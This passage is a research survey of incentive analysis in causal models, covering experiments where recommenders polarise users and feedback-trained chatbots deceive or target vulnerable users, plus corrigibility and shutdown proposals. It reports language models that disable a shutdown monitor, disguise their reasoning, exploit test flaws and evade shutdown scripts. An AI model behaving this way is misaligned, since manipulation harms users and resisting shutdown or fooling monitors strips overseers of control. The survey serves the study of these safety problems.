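Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, discusses its limits in a doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). Carey explains that the graphical test is conclusive only when it finds no path. A path means that some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. The test also cannot measure how strong an incentive is.

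Even the negative result depends on a correct diagram. A designer who leaves out the arrow from posts to opinions will conclude that the recommender has nothing to gain from changing those opinions.

The result can also depend on which part of a system the designer calls the agent. Carey considers a program that uses *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward, there is a control incentive on the next state of the world, because that state affects the reward. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, its effect on the next state is a side effect and the control incentive disappears, even though the program behaves the same way.

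An agent can influence a variable without having a control incentive. For example, a recommender may change users' opinions simply because users already like to click on persuasive videos. Knowing that an agent has a control incentive is also not enough to predict the direction of its influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a related distinction between intending to influence a variable and intending to bring about a specific outcome.

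Finally, the definition concerns optimal strategies, and a trained agent may be far from optimal. A prediction that a particular agent will manipulate an input for the sake of its objective therefore needs three conditions:

- **Influence:** the agent can change the input.
- **Gain:** its objective gives a higher score if it does.
- **Discovery:** its training or search finds a way to do so.

The graphical test covers influence and the possibility of gain. Discovery has to be studied by experiment.

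### Early experiments on discovery

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can change the data they later receive. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. They built two very simple tests in which an incentive was certainly present, to see which training methods would reveal it.

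In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its score is the squared error. The intended answer is to predict zero for both. However, a prediction above 0.5 for the second number fixes the first number at zero in the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next step. If that variance is above 0.25, the program can reduce its total error by predicting the second number badly.

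In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent the objective of maximising only its current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperation would show that the agent was giving up current reward to improve its future situation.

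Learners trained with ordinary methods almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. The measure of performance stayed the same, but learners in large populations often began to make the bad predictions and to cooperate, especially when the intervals between replacements were short.

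A learner that ignores future rewards may still cooperate because selection between learners favours those whose earlier moves improved their current situation. A misleading correlation can also lead to cooperation, even without selection between learners. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so cooperation tends to appear alongside high rewards. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

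Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always raised the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training. Because some change was inevitable in this simulation, only the increase is evidence that population-based training discovered how to gain by influencing users.

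### Recommenders that plan ahead

Later studies trained recommenders to maximise clicks over many recommendations, which explicitly rewarded planning ahead. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A user on the strong left, for example, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. This is a much simplified version of an effect that researchers have observed on social media.

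A Q-learning agent trained on five such users learned to treat left-wing users in three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles to find out what the user liked.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked but which made them more left-wing.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

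It learned the reverse for right-wing users, and it applied the same strategy to partisan users it had not encountered before. Like steering a user's taste in the earlier calculation, this strategy brings a loss at first and a larger gain later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between whether an agent could learn to tamper with a user's preferences and whether it does. Tampering is *learnable* if the agent can gain by affecting those preferences. The agent *exploits* tampering if its recommendations differ in some situation from those the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. The second definition is useful because it does not count every change in a user's opinions as tampering.

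The agent gained little by polarising users in this simulation. A simple strategy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then used whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards and polarised users only by chance. The agent still learned the polarising strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training. They had deliberately used a basic form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy, so the agent was almost certain to find it. The large neural networks in commercial recommenders have no such guarantee.

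*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that planned ahead with one that maximised only immediate engagement. The simulated users chose more predictably when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could increase engagement by inducing those preferences. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated sessions. The last two rows score the same chosen items by preferences other than those the user held at the time.

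| Preferences used to score the items | Immediate engagement only | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| the user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| those the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Planning ahead scored almost a third higher on the usual measure of engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth nothing when judged by their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting has this property.

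The recommender that did not plan ahead also moved users' preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. It had no incentive to change them, so the shift was a side effect of showing people what they would click on at that moment.

### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same problem in chatbots. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot. They continued until the ratings stopped improving.

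| Setting | Why bad behaviour earns good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| therapy-like conversations | some users want approval for harmful plans | to encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| booking a ticket | the user cannot see that the booking failed | to say that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| advice on a risky action | users who go ahead enjoy it and rate later replies higher | to leave out the risks |
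| political questions | users like agreement | to agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the training method explored only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed the behaviour.

Some of these settings are better evidence than others that an agent will change its inputs. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly gives users the approval they already want. In the booking setting, it deceives them about a fact. The advice setting is the closest to steering, because the chatbot changes what the user does, which changes the later ratings. It is also the one that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, because users who choose the harmful action always have a good experience.

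In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the therapy users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and to treat everyone else properly. It learned to do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. As with the recommender that recognises steerable users, a system that can target people can gain from manipulation however few of them are vulnerable. Targeting also makes manipulation harder to detect, and this chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

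Attempts to prevent the behaviour during training had mixed results. Adding conversations from safety datasets had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from travelling, for example by questioning the weather at their destination. The filter blocked one way of avoiding a bad rating, but the chatbot still gained just as much by avoiding one.

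Harmful behaviour hardly increased when Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, although longer conversations might be expected to increase it by giving the agent more time to benefit from influencing the user. They attribute this result to unstable training. If they are right, a better training method could produce more manipulation from the same objective.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which used human participants and found that training on human feedback can make a language model better at persuading its raters that wrong answers are right. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater.

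More recent work covers more settings and real decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It extends results that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. The study measures how effectively a model changes what people believe and do, which the earlier simulations assumed it could, and how inclined the model is to use manipulative tactics. But neither measure isolates the effect of the model's training objective, so the study cannot show whether a reward for user approval caused the tactics. The most direct evidence on that question still comes from simulated users.

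### When a condition is missing

The experiments support the claim that an objective leads to manipulation when it does not separate what the agent controls from what the environment decides, but only if influence, gain and discovery are all present. None of the objectives in the table below makes this separation, yet some of the agents do not manipulate anything.

| Agent | Influence | Gain | Discovery | Result |
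|---|---|---|---|---|
| lottery player that imitates lucky episodes | no | no | – | chooses badly |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, with a centrist user | no | no | – | shows what the user already likes |
| click recommender with ten items to show | yes | no | – | leaves the user's taste alone |
| ordinary learners in the tests by Krueger and colleagues | yes | yes | no | behave as intended |
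| Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, with a partisan user | yes | yes | yes | polarises the user |
| chatbot with 2 per cent vulnerable users | yes | yes | yes | targets those users |

The agent did not try to change the centrist user's preferences, which the simulation gave it no way to do. This case is particularly clear because the same agent, with the same objective and training, polarised every other user.

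A designer should not assume that a missing condition will stay missing. The agent may discover new options, and a recommender that gains nothing by influencing users over ten items may gain a good deal if the company starts to measure clicks per month. The agent's failure to discover how to influence its inputs is the least dependable safeguard, because Krueger and colleagues removed it by adding a selection procedure that many engineers would consider a routine improvement. An agent that has not manipulated anybody may therefore have the same faulty objective as one that has.

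The three conditions also do not cover every way an agent can interfere with its inputs. A synthesis tool may block an assumption even when its objective ranks blocking and serving equally, and the recommender that ignored the future still shifted its users' preferences. In both cases the agent gains nothing by interfering, so a designer who removes the gain still has to check what the agent does to its inputs.

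## Objectives that remove the gain from influence

A designer often cannot prevent an agent from influencing an input, but can remove the control incentive by computing the score so that the agent gains nothing from this influence.

### Scoring an action as if it had not changed the input

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning designers cannot easily write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because few designers would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should produce. A share price is another, because the law may forbid deliberately moving it.

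Let Z be the delicate state, a the agent's action and ā a default action. Write Z_a for the value Z takes if the agent chooses a. An ordinary agent maximises the average of U(a, Z_a). A *path-specific objective* replaces this with the average of

U(a, Z_ā),

which is the utility of a if Z had developed as it would have under the default action. The agent still gets credit for everything it achieves by other routes. In the causal diagram, this cuts every path from the decision to the utility that runs through Z, so the agent has no control incentive on Z.

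The earlier recommender could steer a user's taste over 100 posts. Let the taste be Z and ordinary recommendations the default.

| Posts shown | Clicks with the taste they produce | Clicks with the taste under ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 50 | 50 |
| steering | 75 | 30 |

The ordinary objective uses the first column of clicks and favours steering. The path-specific objective uses the second and favours ordinary posts.

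The agent can still respond to the delicate state. In a second example, a robot is fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and gets 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate state, the robot takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because each decision starts from where the person actually is. Farquhar and colleagues also considered a robot that acts at random one time in ten and so sometimes pushes the person by mistake. Its average reward is 1.43. If 11 is subtracted for each push, it averages 0.9 and the ordinary robot scores −1.

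To compute Z_ā, the designer can simulate a trusted strategy, use a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or hold that state fixed at its current value. The result must not depend on the action under evaluation, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate state.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where population-based training had increased the change in users' interests. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and they ran it 100 times for 2,000 steps. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, since a recommender may reasonably win loyalty by being good. The recommenders' scores on the path-specific objective determined which ones the training copied.

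All three methods slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary scoring, and simulating a default strategy worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

The simulated users' interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even if it has no incentive to change their interests.

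Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. A user's beliefs, for example, would be unstable if the articles that most interested the user also happened to be radicalising. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

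The method also depends on the effect of an action along only some paths. Beyond a single step, no experiment can isolate this effect, because the same later events carry the action's effects both through the delicate state and around it. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions to estimate it.

### Learning an objective while acting

An agent that learns its objective from people while it acts might influence their answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its objective. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

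Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs 1 whatever the answer.

| Parent asked | Score if banking is the right career | Score if medicine is the right career | Objective adopted | Score under that objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother under either objective. But an agent that maximises its score under whichever objective it ends up with compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, so it asks the mother. It accepts a sure loss of 1 in order to choose its objective.

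To define the problem exactly, let h be a complete history and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after h. The average reward function after h is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) · R.

The process is *unriggable* if, from every history so far h₀, the expected result

Σ_h P(h | h₀, π) · e(h)

is the same for every strategy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ), one set for each possible environment μ, such that

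P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

Facts about the environment then determine the objective, and the agent's actions can change only how much it knows about those facts.

The same rule for adopting a parent's answer can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes.

| What the child believes | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Learning process |
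|---|---|---|---|
| mother says banker, father says doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |
| all four combinations of answers are equally likely | half each | half each | unriggable but influenceable |
| the parents agree, with either answer equally likely | half each | half each | uninfluenceable |

The process in the second row is influenceable because the parents may disagree. If they do, the objective depends on the choice of parent rather than on any fact about the environment.

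Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging its definition over all histories that can follow h₀ gives Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h₀), which does not contain π. The converse is false, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one over a large enough set of environments with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best strategies. The uninfluenceable process may use odd reward functions. In the second row, for example, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent reward is 3/2 times the banker's reward minus 1/2 times the doctor's.

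An agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of the kind in the first example, but it can still manipulate what it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. Each reward function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

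### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by fixing a default strategy π₀ and using the objective the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h).

They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the envelope would have contained.

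The test of the method used a small grid with money for a banker, a stethoscope for a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The default strategy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct, although the father was nearer.

| Beliefs about the parents | What the ordinary learner does | Its score under the correct objective | Score with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, although it can predict her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
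| both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four combinations equally likely | asks the father | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner avoids asking a question because it can predict the answer. Until it asks, its objective stays half banker and half doctor, and taking the money scores 4.9 under that objective.

This protection makes the objective harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. To avoid this, a designer must decide many details in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

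### Tampering with the reward

An agent may also interfere with the mechanism that computes its reward. In a grid designed by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. Its reward at time t is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area).

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. Visiting a user corrects the settings. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch each setting between −1 and +1.

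An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_t), where S_t is the state at time t and θ_t the settings at that time. One remedy is for the agent to maximise the sum of R(S_t; θ_k) instead, so that it judges all future states by the settings at the time k when it chooses. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a path-specific objective with the settings as delicate state. This objective leads to two quite different agents, depending on how the agent predicts its own later behaviour.

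| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| ordinary | switches both settings to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| uses current settings and expects its later choices to follow any new ones | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| uses current settings and plans as if its later choices would too | neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and collects diamonds after the correction |
| learns the intended settings from the user | visits the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |

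The agent in the second row protects its mistaken objective because a correction would change what it does later. The agent in the third row ignores that effect when planning, so it has no reason to resist the correction. The last agent, which uses uninfluenceable learning, is the only one that seeks the correction.

These results depend on causal assumptions. The first remedy fails if the settings affect the world directly. For example, if other agents can read the settings, the agent may change them to convince those agents that it will cooperate. The learning agent may go too far in seeking information, for instance by forcibly interrogating the user. It may also dismiss a genuine correction if its model of how users give corrections is wrong. With the counterfactual method, an agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default strategy.

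Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from tampering with the information the reward depends on, as when an agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera. Their main suggestion is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that plans as if its way of forming beliefs will stay the same gains nothing by deceiving itself. However, the reward mechanism must interpret those beliefs correctly.

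### Compensation for being switched off

Almost any objective gives an agent some reason to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, since an agent that has stopped cannot achieve anything further. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed adjusting the agent's utility so that it expects the same utility from both outcomes of an event, such as a signal that destroys it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the pressing, builds only other agents that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. After a first action a, the agent receives

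- U_N if the button stays unpressed;
- U_S + f(a) if someone presses it,

where the compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

In both cases the agent then expects E[U_N | unpressed; a], so the probability of a press drops out of its decision.

In the following example, the agent always shuts down after a press. The last three columns show its expected score if shutdown scores 0, if it scores 20, and with the compensating term.

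| Action | Value if unpressed | Chance of a press | Shutdown pays 0 | Shutdown pays 20 | Compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| obstruct the button | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

With no added reward for a press, the agent obstructs the button, and with an added reward of 20, it provokes a press. A fixed reward of 10 would work here but would become wrong as soon as the agent's prospects changed, whereas the compensating term adjusts automatically.

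*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends the opposite approach, in which the agent's goal is to be shut down. An agent with this goal would switch itself off if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that an agent without access to its own shutdown button could threaten or harm people until they pressed it.

### Why indifference is not enough

Soares and colleagues found two serious defects in the compensated utility. First, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort. The agent will not make that effort, however much damage the machines would do after a press, because greater damage lowers E[U_S | pressed; a] and the compensating term rises by the same amount.

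Second, the agent plans as though nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | unpressed; a] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The arm has no effect on the coin, but it makes bad news coincide with a press, for which the agent is fully compensated.

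*Causal indifference*, a 2016 proposal by Taylor, corrects both defects. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write its objective as the sum of two averages:

E[R_N | do(unpressed)] + E[R_S | do(pressed)].

R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown rewards, and "do" means that something outside the agent's control sets the button. Setting the button to "unpressed" does not change the coin, so the arm adds nothing to the value of 5. The second term also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose writing the stopping software lowers the normal value from 10 to 9 and prevents damage of 5 after a press. Writing it then scores 9 + 0 = 9, and leaving it out scores 10 − 5 = 5. This is again a path-specific objective, which cuts the path from the agent's action to the button.

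A causally indifferent agent still has no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to press the shutdown button. It may also make people so dependent on it that they are afraid to shut it down. Carey and Everitt therefore define three properties that together ensure the agent does people no harm on average. The agent is *obedient* if it shuts down whenever somebody asks. It ensures *vigilance* if people always ask it to shut down when letting it keep running would be worse for them. It is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave them no worse off than a neutral baseline.

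### Proposals since 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, no choice of reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a broad class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero or rewire itself to receive a high constant reward. The discount factor is strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent gives some weight to future rewards.

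The construction in Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sets the discount factor to zero. The agent can refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. For each action a, let Q(a, refuse) be the total future reward that the original goal predicts if the agent takes a and refuses updates. The agent receives its new reward when it chooses:

Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates,
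Q(a, refuse) if it refuses them,

for some δ > 0. In one of Hudson's examples, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or make a detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1 and the request comes half the time.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
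| go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| disable requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. It also gains nothing from the arm that presses the button after tails, because its score is calculated as if there were a refusal whichever way the coin lands.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed that they planned to do so. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases under the original goal and in 1 per cent under the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent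 to 0.1 per cent. They still tried to exploit the tests about 90 per cent of the time. This was expected, because the transformation makes a goal correctable without improving it.

The transformed agent would not spend resources to repair a broken update channel, because its score is calculated as if no update takes effect. The objective also does not discourage ways of blocking updates that use no resources. Hudson adds a penalty to stop the agent from building other agents that resist correction, but this requires a list of the actions that would create them.

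The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed another approach in 2025, in which an agent compares only histories of the same length, so that it never gives up anything to prolong its own operation. Hudson objects that such an agent may perform worse, because it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Thorstad (2026) argues more generally in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the problem reduce performance considerably. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first update request, but the proof assumes that the agent loses nothing by refusing and can compute Q correctly.

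Thorstad also examines Thornley's earlier theorem that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed. One premise is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. A designer can reject that premise by giving the agent a preference, or a rule, against tampering.

### Motive and constraint

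All these objectives work by changing the agent's motives. Carey distinguishes a control incentive from an *impact incentive*, which also covers influence that is a side effect. Indifference removes only the control incentive. A non-conflicting strategy, by contrast, must always leave the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions made about it, whatever the agent's motives.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on a charging pad, and the pad lies in front of a door that cannot open while the robot is there. The door does not affect the robot's reward, so the robot has no incentive to block it. Under a path-specific objective that treats the door as delicate state, the robot still stays on the pad forever, a behavior that non-conflicting synthesis rules out.

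The constraint has the opposite weakness. The robot in the earlier example, which saved battery by keeping the door shut, could block the door for 999 of every 1,000 steps and still be non-conflicting. A path-specific objective would give the robot no credit for that saving, because it would score the robot as if the door had opened as often as usual.

Removing a motive also does not prevent behaviour that has another cause. Thorstad describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen language models evaded a shutdown script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. In follow-up work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, the evasion disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply, so at least part of the evasion may have come from unclear instructions.

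Carey and Everitt also propose a constraint for the shutdown problem. Their algorithm maximises reward only among strategies that are obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance. But vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the person, and a designer who knew that could have the agent maximise it directly.

The methods also differ in how much the designer, or the agent's own model, has to know about causes.

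| Method | Rules out | Still allows | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | changing a delicate state for gain | changing it as a side effect | which variables are delicate, and how they would develop by default |
| Uninfluenceable learning | steering the objective it learns | pressing people for information | which facts determine the right objective, or what people would have said |
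| Utility indifference | paying to change the chance of a press | neglecting the button, arranging presses after bad news | none beyond predictions for each action, with and without a press |
| Causal indifference | both of those defects as well | leaving people uninformed | what would follow if something else set the button |
| Hudson's transformation | paying to avoid updates | blocking updates as a side effect | what each action would achieve if the agent refused updates |
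| Non-conflicting strategy | permanent blocking, for any reason | long temporary blocking | every move open to each side, but no probabilities |

Even if a designer combines a path-specific objective with a non-conflicting strategy, the robot on the charging pad may still block the door for 999 steps in every 1,000, because the objective excludes the blocking and the non-conflict constraint allows it. To protect the person at the door, the designer would also have to limit how long the robot may stay on the pad.
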